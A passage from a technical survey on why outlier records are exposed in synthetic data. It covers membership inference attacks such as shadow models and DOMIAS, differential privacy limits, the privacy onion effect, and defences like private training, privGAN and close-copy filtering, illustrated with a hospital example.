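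Results from ten hand-picked people can show that some outliers are badly exposed, but not that outliers in general are. Niederhametner (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, a thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, tested the general claim by attacking every record in the training half of four small medical datasets. She used four generators and five ways of labelling outliers, which gave 80 comparisons. The attack recognised outliers significantly more often than other records in only six comparisons, when about four would be expected by chance at the 5% significance level she used. With TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables, outliers were harder to recognise than other records, by 16 percentage points on average.

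Her result is weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. She trained only two generators for each target, one with the record and one without, and in most settings the attack was little better than guessing, so it could hardly show who is more at risk. Meeus and colleagues used far more shadow models and did find that the most isolated people were more exposed than random ones. Even so, a label from outlier-detection software is a poor substitute for testing the person's record.

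### The density-ratio attack

An attacker who cannot train shadow models could instead estimate how dense the synthetic data are at the target's record. Density alone is misleading, though. It is high around a typical heart patient whether or not he was in the training data, and low around the woman even if her record raised it considerably. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, therefore divide it by the density of real people at the same point, estimated from a reference dataset. Their attack, DOMIAS, gives a record *x* the score

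$$\frac{p_{\text{synthetic}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the generator has put extra density on the record. The ratio stays the same if the attacker rescales the data, for example by taking the logarithm of hospital charges, because rescaling multiplies both densities by the same factor.

Van Breugel and colleagues tested DOMIAS on a heart failure dataset of about 40,000 patients, using synthetic data generated by TVAE. The attack was significantly more successful against a small cluster of patients taking a particular type of blood-pressure drug than against patients overall. Most earlier attacks had made this group look safer than the rest. These patients are more like the hospital's 99 children than like the lone woman, because they have one another as neighbours.

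The reference density is hard to estimate for a single outlier. A reference set of 10,000 people may contain nobody like the woman, so the attacker has to guess a very small density and then divide by it. Van Breugel and colleagues note that small errors in this density can cause large errors in the score.

### How mode collapse affects the ratio

The ratio is closely related to the leave-one-out score, which compares a record's probability under models trained with and without it. Let *p*<sub>without</sub> be the density the same generator would have learned without the record. Then

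$$\frac{p_{\text{synthetic}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}=\frac{p_{\text{synthetic}}(x)}{p_{\text{without}}(x)}\times\frac{p_{\text{without}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

The logarithm of the first factor is the leave-one-out score, apart from the randomness of training. The second factor measures how well the generator covers that region in general, and it is the same for members (people whose records were in the training data) and non-members. If the generator covers the population well, the second factor is near 1 and the ratio measures memorisation. Mode collapse moves the second factor far from 1.

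Suppose a generator has collapsed onto two groups and produces about five times too many records of each, as in the earlier example of four generators. It has almost dropped the region around an outlier, where the density is a hundredth of what it should be, but training on the outlier's record raises the density there twentyfold:

| Person | Effect of own record | Coverage of region | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
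| Outlier, member | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Similar outlier, non-member | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Person in a surviving group, member | 1.01 | 5 | 5.05 |
| Person in a surviving group, non-member | 1 | 5 | 5 |

An attacker who flags everyone with a ratio above 1 as a member flags both people from the surviving group, although one was never in the data. The outlier looks like a non-member even though it changed the model far more. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, likewise notes that GANs often under-represent some records and that this makes attacks harder.

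The outlier is harder to detect only because the attacker applies one threshold to every record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) criticises attacks on classifiers for this, because a single threshold assumes that all records have a similar effect on the model, when outliers have a much larger one. An attacker with shadow models can compare the outlier's 0.2 with the 0.01 expected without that record and see the twentyfold difference. This works best if the shadow models collapse in the same way as the real generator. If they drop different groups from one training run to the next, the differences between runs can hide the effect of one record.

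### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

These tests estimate the influence of particular records. Differential privacy sets a limit for every possible record in advance. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

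Training methods usually achieve differential privacy by limiting each record's contribution and adding random noise. Synthetic data from a differentially private model have the same guarantee, because nothing computed from the model alone can reveal more about the training records than the model itself does.

When δ is zero, the guarantee caps the leave-one-out score at epsilon, as van den Burg and Williams show. Let the procedure be "train a generator and draw one synthetic record", and let *S* contain only the record *x<sub>i</sub>*. The definition then gives

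$$P_A(x_i\mid D)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P_A(x_i\mid D\setminus\{x_i\})$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives a score of at most ε. For continuous data, the same argument applies to a tiny region around the record.

With an epsilon of 1, including a record can multiply the density at that record by at most *e*, or about 2.7. In the kernel density example, the lone record at 6 raised the density there by a factor of about 550,000, so the estimate could satisfy the definition only with an epsilon of at least 13. A private generator has to spread out or shrink the peak over such a record, which also reduces accuracy.

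The same definition limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker guesses "in" with probability *a* when the record is in the data and *b* when it is not. Then *a* can be at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>*b*, and applying the definition to the guess "out" means that 1 − *b* can be at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>(1 − *a*). Together these give

$$a-b\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

An attack's highest possible advantage is about 0.05 at an epsilon of 0.1, 0.46 at 1 and 0.99 at 5. The guarantee therefore rules out very little when epsilon is large, although actual attacks may fall well below the limit.

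A positive δ weakens the cap most for records that the generator would otherwise be very unlikely to produce. Suppose a generator trained without the woman's record would produce it with a probability of one in a billion. With an epsilon of 1 and a δ of one in 100,000, the definition allows that probability to rise to about one in 100,000 when her record is included, an increase by a factor of 10,000. The record would still appear rarely, but its score could reach about 9. Zhao and colleagues warn that the failures δ permits can concentrate on rare and minority records.

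Epsilon is also a maximum, and most people's privacy loss may be far below it. Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, set out a bound for each record when a procedure computes some statistics and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ:

$$\varepsilon_i\le\frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)}$$

Here α<sub>*i*</sub> is how far the statistics move when record *i* is removed. When σ is 5 and δ is one in 100,000, the bound is about 0.97 for a record that moves the statistics by 1 and about 0.097 for one that moves them by 0.1. The same noise therefore gives more protection to the person whose record has less influence.

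Removing an outlier sometimes changes the statistics no more than removing any other record. If the hospital publishes a noisy count for each diagnosis, removing either the woman or a heart patient lowers one count by 1, so an attacker who knew every other patient would find the two equally hard to detect. An attacker who knows only roughly how many heart patients there are learns little about any one of them from a count near 4,900, but a count near 1 for the woman's disease suggests that she is in the data. Differential privacy limits what even an attacker who knows every other patient can learn.

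### Why a low score is not a guarantee

Differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 caps the score at 1, but Van den Burg and Williams point out that the converse does not necessarily hold. A generator may fail to satisfy differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 even if the highest score in the dataset is 1.

The score measures change only at the record itself, but a record can alter the output elsewhere. Suppose adding the woman's record disrupts a GAN's training so that it stops generating children, and the GAN never generates anyone like her, with or without her record. The density at her record stays near zero, yet an attacker could detect that she was in the training data from the absence of children in the output. The score also applies to only one dataset. A typical heart patient scores close to zero in this hospital's data but could score highly in a children's hospital's data, and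 the guarantee has to hold for both.

Estimates from a limited number of training runs can also miss rare failures. If a record leaks in one run in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that it will not leak in any of 100 test runs.

A failed attack is weak evidence of privacy, because a different attack might have succeeded. In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward and Wang (2025) compared attacks across many generators and datasets and found that none was always the best. Van Breugel and colleagues likewise warn against using DOMIAS to certify that data are private.

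A successful attack, however, can disprove a claimed guarantee. Stadler and colleagues attacked published implementations of PATE-GAN and PrivBayes (a private version of BayNet), both with an epsilon of 0.1. The limit they used, *e*<sup>ε</sup> − 1, caps the attacker's advantage at about 0.11, but the advantage was above 0.9 for two of the five Texas outliers. Both programs took the range of each numeric column and the list of categories directly from the real data, without adding noise. An outlier's extreme value could therefore widen a range in the synthetic data, and a rare category could appear in that data only if the person it belonged to was in the training set.

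After Stadler and colleagues supplied the ranges and categories separately, most outliers were within the limit. For the others, they suspected either further flaws in the programs or a link between the training data and the data they used to set the ranges. A hospital that relies on differential privacy therefore needs to check the program as well as the proof, and attacking outliers is a good way to look for errors.

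### Average risk and individual risk

Even when a privacy test uses a strong attack, averaging the results over all records can hide the people the attack exposes. If an attacker can identify one of a hospital's 5,000 patients with certainty but can only guess about the other 4,999, the average advantage is 0.0002.

A measure that El Emam and colleagues studied shows how this happens in practice. An attacker has a list of people and claims that someone was in the training data if a synthetic row differs from their record in no more than a set number of columns, usually about five. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of claims that are right) with recall (the share of members found):

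$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

El Emam and colleagues compare this with *F*<sub>max</sub>, the score for claiming that everyone on the list was in the data, and calculate

$$M=\frac{F_1-F_{\max}}{1-F_{\max}}$$

They treat a value of up to 0.2 as acceptable. Suppose the attacker lists 1,000 people, of whom 100 were patients. Claiming that all 1,000 were patients gives a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.18. An attack that names ten patients with no mistakes has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, which gives the same F1 score. *M* is therefore zero, and the data pass, although the attacker has identified ten people with certainty. Reporting the share of members found at a very low rate of false alarms would reveal the problem.

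Even a separate score for each person can mislead if it averages over different datasets. Many tests, including the one by Stadler and colleagues, draw a new dataset for every trial. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person may be an outlier in one sample and have close neighbours in another. The paper compares this usual test with one that keeps the actual dataset. In the second test, half of the generators train on that dataset and half on a version with the target swapped for someone else. Apart from the swap, only the random start of training varies.

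They attacked all 1,000 people in a dataset from Adult and 100 from the UK census, and counted a person as high-risk if the attack scored above 0.8 on the actual dataset. With Synthpop, the usual test missed 94% of the high-risk people in both datasets. With BayNet, it missed 73% in Adult and 67% in the census.

These rates exaggerate the typical error, because someone who scores 0.81 in one test and 0.79 in the other counts as missed. For Synthpop on Adult, the two scores differed by more than 0.1 for only 15% of people, but the largest difference was 0.26. A hospital about to release synthetic data needs the result for its own patients rather than an average over datasets it might have collected.

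Records still differ in privacy risk under differential privacy. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, attacked unusual records, records with rare labels and random records in four collections of text. They used real records, each included only once, whereas tests with canaries often repeat an artificial text many times. Without differential privacy, the best attacks on the high-risk groups scored 0.79 to 0.83, little or no better than attacks on random records. With differential privacy, the scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.65, but it removed more of the leakage for random records than for high-risk ones.

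Under differential privacy, a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage. Sun and colleagues could not predict which records these would be from any of their attributes, and different records leaked under different generators. Part of this concentration may be chance, since ranking records by noisy scores puts some at the top through lucky guesses. But Stadler and colleagues also found that the most exposed outliers changed with the generator, so a hospital cannot safely reuse a list of vulnerable patients after switching generators.

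Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting risk separately for different groups of records. A hospital could also report the highest individual score and the number of patients above a chosen level. The highest score is partly due to luck. If a test uses 100 synthetic datasets made with each person's record and 100 made without it, and nothing leaks, the highest score among 1,000 people would still be expected to reach about 0.63. Repeating the test on the highest-scoring people with newly trained generators separates real leaks from lucky guesses.

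### Uniqueness and influence compared

Uniqueness depends on the other records in the data, while influence also depends on the generator. The two often coincide, but either can occur without the other:

| | Changes the generator's output | Hardly changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolated record** | The 31-year-old woman, if the generator forms a peak over her record. Distance to neighbours and shadow models both flag her. | The same woman, if the generator ignores her record. Only distance to neighbours flags her. |
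| **Record with close neighbours** | A heart patient of 97 whose age sets the top of the range. Only shadow models flag him. | A typical heart patient of 70. Neither measure flags him. |

The woman appears twice because her isolation is the same whichever generator the hospital uses. A generator that fits one broad bell curve to all the patients would barely change if she were removed from the training data. A GAN might produce no records like hers, though its discriminator could still have memorised her record. Her isolation alone is not enough to tell whether a particular generator has protected her.

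The man of 97 looks ordinary because several patients of 95 and 96 have the same illness and live nearby. If the program takes the age range from the data, synthetic patients can be as old as 97 with his record but only 96 without it. Stadler and colleagues found the same flaw in the two private generators. A shadow-model test that includes the highest age in each synthetic dataset can detect it, and the leave-one-out score would too, because a patient of 97 is impossible without his record. Some of the most memorised CIFAR-10 photographs in van den Burg and Williams's experiments also look ordinary, though they are less obvious cases.

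In Niederhametner's experiments, the shadow-model attack rated at most about 40% of the records labelled as outliers as high-risk. Her attack was weak, so the true overlap may be larger, but a hospital that tested only its outliers would probably miss some of the people its generator exposes.

Shadow models do not falsely flag the man of 70 when a synthetic row matches him by chance, since the match is about as likely when the generator is trained without him. But a patient's two nearly identical admissions belong in the same cell of the table, and neither measure flags them even though the generator may copy them. To detect that risk, the hospital has to search the synthetic data for copies or repeat the influence test with both admissions removed.

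## Reducing the exposure of outliers and what it costs

A hospital whose generator exposes the 31-year-old woman can leave her record out of the training data, limit its effect on training, or try to keep close copies of it out of the output. Most of these defences also make the synthetic data less accurate about people like her, and some shift the risk to other patients.

### Removing the most exposed records

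A generator that never trains on the woman's record cannot depend on it and can match it only by chance. Removal therefore protects her on all three questions: influence, reproduction and detection. The other patients may not benefit. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested this on image classifiers:

1. They trained 200,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used membership inference to measure how exposed each of the 50,000 images was.
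2. They removed the 5,000 most exposed images, which were mostly atypical or mislabelled.
3. They trained new classifiers on the remaining data and repeated the attack.

With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the original attack recognised 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that the researchers planned to keep. The attack on the new classifiers recognised 0.6% of those 45,000, because some images that had been safe became vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of outliers exposes the next.

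The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations for the effect. Of the 5,000 most exposed images, 4,974 were the same under two independent sets of classifiers, so noise in the scores was not the cause. Removing 5,000 random images instead hardly changed the attack's success, so the smaller dataset was not the cause either. The effect also persisted after they removed near duplicates. Adding 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100 did not make the remaining images safer, so freed capacity to memorise other images did not explain the effect.

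Removing outliers seems to have exposed some other images because a few similar outliers had partly hidden each of them. For ten of the images whose exposure rose most, removing all 5,000 outliers raised the attacker's average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing only 25 influential images for each of the ten produced more than half of that increase.

The kernel density example shows how this could happen in a generator. Suppose 998 records follow the normal distribution and two more lie at 5.8 and 6. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the record at 5.8 has a leave-one-out score of only about 2, because the kernel of the record at 6 also covers that position. A ranking by distance to the five nearest neighbours would put the record at 6 first, since it is slightly further from the rest. Removing that record raises the score of the one at 5.8 to about 12.

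There is little evidence from real generators of the onion effect, in which removing the most exposed records exposes others. Carlini and colleagues tested only classifiers, and a survey, *Security and Privacy on Generative Data in AIGC* (2023), found very few studies of the effect. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that removing some email addresses and retraining a language model from scratch could make other addresses extractable. This is similar, but it concerns whether a model reproduces training data, whereas Carlini and colleagues measured whether an attacker could detect that a record was used in training. For generators of tables and images, the onion effect remains an inference. When Plasencia Palacios and colleagues removed up to a tenth of the records, most attacks on two of their three datasets did not clearly weaken. This fits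 the onion effect, but their averages cannot show whether newly isolated people had replaced the removed ones.

Removal also discards information about small groups. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) measures how well attackers can fill in the unknown values of a person's record. Against TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, the attack scored 8.4% for American Indian and Alaska Native people, who made up 1.1% of the data, and 1.2% for the White majority. Against cell suppression, an older method that withholds identifying values, it scored 4.1% for American Indian and Alaska Native people and 29.8% for White people. The smallest group was safer because cell suppression had removed its most heavily suppressed records. The attack scored 61.0% for Black people, whose records cell suppression had partly retained.

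Because of the onion effect, if several patients with rare illnesses ask for their records to be deleted, the patients who remain may become easier to identify, and an earlier privacy test no longer applies to them. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could choose which records to have deleted in order to expose a particular person.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits influence, and through it detection and any increase in copying that the record itself causes. For neural networks, the usual method changes each training step:

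1. For each record in the batch *B*, compute the gradient *g<sub>i</sub>*, the change in the parameters that would fit this record better.
2. Clip the gradient by shrinking it to length *C* if it is longer.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to *C*, and update the model with the result:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i\in B}g_i\min\left\{1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right\}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

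In a GAN, only the discriminator needs this treatment, because the generator never receives a real record.

Both parts of the method affect rare records most. A record that the model fits badly tends to have a long gradient, which clipping shortens more. Noise then hides patterns that only a few records share. Suppose one step uses all 5,000 patients and σ is 5, so the noise in any direction is typically about 5*C*. If the 4,900 heart patients all pull the model in the same direction, their combined effect can reach 4,900*C*, almost 1,000 times the noise. The 99 children's effect can reach about 20 times the noise, but the woman's can reach only a fifth of it. Repeating the step many times would let her signal build up, but each step uses some of the privacy budget, so a small epsilon allows only a few steps.

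PrivBayes adds noise to counts instead. If it spends an epsilon of 0.1 on a single table of counts, the noise has an average size of 10. The program then replaces negative counts with zero, which turns a true count *c* into an average of

$$c+5e^{-c/10}$$

Therefore, a combination of values that no patient has gets an average count of 5, and the woman's combination gets about 5.5. A combination shared by 99 children stays at about 99. The woman is well hidden, but the synthetic data now include many patients with combinations that no real patient has, and these invented patients take up part of the heart patients' share.

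PATE-GAN divides the real data among several "teacher" discriminators. They vote on whether a generated record looks real, and a "student" discriminator learns from the votes with noise added. Only one teacher receives an outlier's record, so the others can easily outvote that teacher.

### Unequal effects on groups

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, measured how such methods change the sizes of groups. PrivBayes made large and small groups more equal in size. They call this a Robin Hood effect and attribute it to the replacement of negative counts. PATE-GAN had the opposite "Matthew" effect, making large groups larger and small ones smaller. When one sex made up less than 10% of the Adult data or less than 25% of the Texas data, PATE-GAN generated hardly any records of that sex, except at an epsilon of 0.01. A third generator, DP-WGAN, which clips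 gradients and adds noise, had mixed effects.

Even without privacy noise, PATE-GAN generated no 8s when trained on a version of MNIST with the digit 8 cut to a tenth of its usual frequency. Classifiers trained on synthetic data generally lost more accuracy on the smaller group, whether the generator had increased or reduced that group's share of the data. PrivBayes adds records to small groups, but these records contain little reliable information about the groups' members.

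More recent work separates the cost of noise from the cost of using one model for everyone. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, used about 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, with about ten times as many white people as black people. They compared one AIM model for the whole population with separate models for four groups. The groups do not overlap, so each separate model can use nearly the full epsilon. The table gives the average error over all pairs of columns, from 0 for identical distributions to 100 for distributions with no overlap:

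| AIM model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no noise | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Separate models, no noise | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| One model, epsilon of 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Separate models, epsilon of 1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

Even without noise, the single model described black people much less accurately. Andrey and colleagues suggest, from experiments on artificial data, that a single model can select relationships between columns that suit the majority but are too simple for a minority. Separate models removed most of the gap when there was no noise, but hardly any of it at an epsilon of 1. They also made classifiers less useful for black people at that epsilon. For black women, the loss in the classifier's score for ranking people by income rose from 1.9 to 2.7 points, while for white women it stayed at 1.6.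 The versions of AIM with and without noise also differ in other ways, so comparisons between the two halves of the table are less reliable than comparisons within each half.

Each of the two smaller groups had roughly 20,000 members, so unequal losses of accuracy are not limited to tiny minorities. For a single outlier, the privacy guarantee itself requires a loss of accuracy, as the kernel density example showed.

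### Giving outliers less weight

Standard private training applies the same limit to every record, although attackers often find outliers easier to identify. Asiaee and colleagues propose a stronger limit for outliers. Their method spends a tenth of epsilon on noisy counts that show how rare each record's values are, then gives rare records a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* below 1 when it learns from the data. Each record's privacy loss is then at most

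$$\varepsilon_i\le\varepsilon_{\text{scoring}}+w_i\,\varepsilon_{\text{training}}$$

With a total epsilon of 1, a record with full weight has a limit of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and a record with a weight of 0.1 has a limit of 0.19. The training noise does not have to increase.

The measured benefit was small. The researchers planted 120 outliers in a simulated dataset of 6,000 records and attacked the most isolated tenth. At an epsilon of 4, the attacker's advantage fell from 0.760 to 0.728, and the synthetic data became slightly less useful. Because the planted outliers shared rare values, they resembled the hospital's children more than the lone woman. On real data, the method helped modestly with breast cancer records at larger epsilons but did not consistently help with the Adult or German credit records. Asiaee and colleagues call the strength of the weighting a policy choice, because outliers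 may belong to minorities that the data should represent accurately.

### Stopping early and rejecting close outputs

Early stopping can prevent copying, as the diffusion experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues showed, but it does not reliably limit influence. A single stopping time may also not suit all the data. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) found in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* that GANs trained on CIFAR-10 learned cars and ships more easily than birds and frogs, and also memorised the easier classes more. Stopping early enough to avoid memorising the cars could leave the birds poorly learned.

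Bai and colleagues' alternative is to stop training the generator only on outputs that are already close to a training image. They measure the distance from each generated image to the nearest training image, using features from an image classifier. If the distance is below a threshold, they exclude the image from the generator's update and draw another. The discriminator still trains on all the images. Among the fifth of a BigGAN's outputs closest to the training data, closer images looked no better than more distant ones, so the researchers reasoned that pulling these outputs closer still would add copying without improving quality.

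Rejection thresholds up to 0.13 reduced memorisation, as measured by Meehan and colleagues' test, with almost no effect on image quality. Higher thresholds reduced it further but made the images worse, and some memorisation remained at 0.16. Training took about twice as long. The method helped most with the classes the model had memorised most. It also worked on a BigGAN trained with randomly altered images, which without rejection had memorised more than the ordinary BigGAN. Altering images to stop the discriminator from memorising them can therefore improve quality without reducing copying.

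This defence targets the copying of training records, but the released generator has no filter, so it can still produce a close copy. A single threshold works poorly for outliers, because an output just beyond it can still identify the woman. Her record also continues to train the discriminator. Bai and colleagues did not test attacks on individual records, so it is unknown how much the method protects outliers.

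### Training several GANs on separate data

Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *PrivGAN*, aim to prevent detection. They divide the training data at random into *N* parts and train a generator *G<sub>i</sub>* and a discriminator *D<sub>i</sub>* on each. An additional "privacy discriminator" tries to tell which generator produced a record, and training penalises the generators when it succeeds. If *V* is the ordinary GAN objective and *D<sub>p</sub><sup>i</sup>* is the probability that the privacy discriminator gives to generator *i*, the full objective is

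$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(V(G_i,D_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_z[\log D_p^{\,i}(G_i(z))]\Big)$$

A larger λ puts more weight on privacy. If one generator copies the woman's record, the privacy discriminator can learn that only this generator produces such patients, because the others trained without her record. All the generators can produce typical heart patients, so the discriminator can't tell which generator made them.

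The researchers trained each model on a tenth of a dataset, then used its discriminator scores to pick the tenth most likely to be training data. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Images | Ordinary GAN | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 46.7% | 14.4% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| Faces (Labeled Faces in the Wild) | 72.4% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 8.6% |
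| CIFAR-10 | 72.3% | 56.8% | 42.4% | 15.4% |

An attack that used only synthetic images started with a smaller advantage over guessing. The task was to identify which of two sets of images had been used for training, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For faces, the attack's accuracy fell from 77% to 55% at λ = 10. On the two simpler datasets, classifiers trained on the synthetic images lost almost no accuracy at λ = 0.1 or 1. As λ rose on MNIST, however, the output became less varied and some digits were overrepresented.

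Mukherjee and colleagues prove that privGAN and an ordinary GAN have the same ideal solution if every part of the data has the same distribution. Large random parts have nearly the same distribution of common patients, but the woman's record can be in only one part. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on records like hers, and a generator can avoid it by dropping them. This follows from the design, but the accuracies in the table are averages, so they do not show how well the method protects outliers, and the method offers no formal guarantee.

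### Restoring missing categories and filtering close copies

Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, a study from February 2026, try to repair mode dropping and remove close copies after training. The repair works as follows:

1. Find every category in the real data that never appears in the synthetic data, such as a particular diagnosis.
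2. Copy the generator, keep its earlier layers fixed and train the later ones on the real rows with that category. If there are fewer than ten such rows, add randomly chosen real rows to make ten.
3. Generate ten rows from the copy, and use them to replace ten synthetic rows that have the column's most common value.
4. Repeat until no category is missing.

The filter gives each real record a radius *r<sub>i</sub>*, the distance to its nearest real neighbour, and treats a synthetic row as unsafe if it falls within any record's radius. To find the worst row, it calculates

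$$M(s)=\min_i\left(d(s,x_i)^2-r_i^2\right)$$

for each row *s*, and replaces the row with the lowest value if a new draw from the original generator is safer. It continues until the share of unsafe rows falls below a chosen limit.

Unlike a single distance threshold, this filter prioritises outliers. If the woman lies 50 units from her nearest neighbour and a heart patient lies 1 unit from his, a copy of her record scores −2,500 and a copy of his scores −1, so the filter replaces hers first. But the limits that worked best were around 0.2 to 0.35, and with a limit of 0.25, almost 1,250 of the hospital's 5,000 synthetic rows could still be unsafe. Filtering also only addresses the copying of records, and Ganev and De Cristofaro showed that the holes it leaves in a large sample can reveal where the outliers are.

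Yavo and colleagues applied the filter to CTGAN and TVAE on credit, heart disease and census data. With moderate limits, it reduced the difference between real and synthetic category frequencies by up to 36% and improved a combined measure of relationships between columns by 10% to 14%. The performance of classifiers trained on the data changed by no more than about one percentage point. The synthetic rows lay further from real records, but attacks that guessed a person's unknown attributes succeeded about as often as before. Stricter limits often made the data less realistic. The researchers did not test membership inference, and they state that the filter does not guarantee differential privacy.

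Their results also show that measures of average usefulness can miss the loss of outliers. Before any repair or filtering, the synthetic heart disease data had far fewer very dense and very sparse regions than the real data, yet several classifiers performed better when trained on it than on the real records.

### The conflict between coverage and protection

The repair and the filter can interfere with each other. Suppose the woman is the only patient with her diagnosis and the generator has dropped it. The repair trains a copy of the generator on her record and nine random ones, which raises her share of the training data from one in 5,000 to one in ten. Some of the ten new rows may then closely resemble her record. Her radius is large, so the filter is likely to mark those rows unsafe. If it replaces them, the new rows come from the original generator, which rarely or never produces her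 diagnosis, so the diagnosis is likely to be missing again. If it keeps them as part of the permitted share of unsafe rows, she may be more exposed than before the repair. This is an inference from the design, which Yavo and colleagues did not test.

Differential privacy shows how far a generator can repair such gaps without exposing someone. Suppose a generator trained without the woman's record would produce someone like her once in a million rows. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including her record can raise this rate to at most about 2.7 in a million, so a release of 5,000 rows has at most about a 1.4% chance of containing someone like her. To match her share of the real data, one in 5,000, her record would have to raise the rate 200-fold, which requires an ε of at least ln 200, or about 5.3.

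The limit is much looser for groups. Applied once for each of the 99 children, the definition allows them together to raise the probability of any output by a factor of up to *e*<sup>99ε</sup>, which is about 20,000 even at an epsilon of 0.1. A private generator can therefore, in principle, learn to produce records of children without revealing much about any one child, although PATE-GAN's results show that real generators may still drop small groups.

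A generator can produce records of young patients with the disease without depending heavily on the woman's record if other patients' records show how the disease varies with age, or if the hospital uses published medical knowledge. The wide kernels in the density example did something similar by spreading probability beyond individual records. Methods that give rare records extra weight carry more risk. The selection method of Shi and colleagues, for example, kept choosing the most isolated images for further training.

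Experiments support parts of this argument. When Yazici and colleagues made GAN training more random, the models copied less but covered the training data less well, and a stronger privacy penalty in privGAN reduced both detection and variety. The conflict is not universal, since Bai and colleagues found that moderate rejection reduced copying with almost no loss of quality. None of these studies restored missing kinds of record and then ran attacks on the records of the people in those regions. Testing the same people's records with shadow models before and after a repair would show whether better coverage had exposed them.
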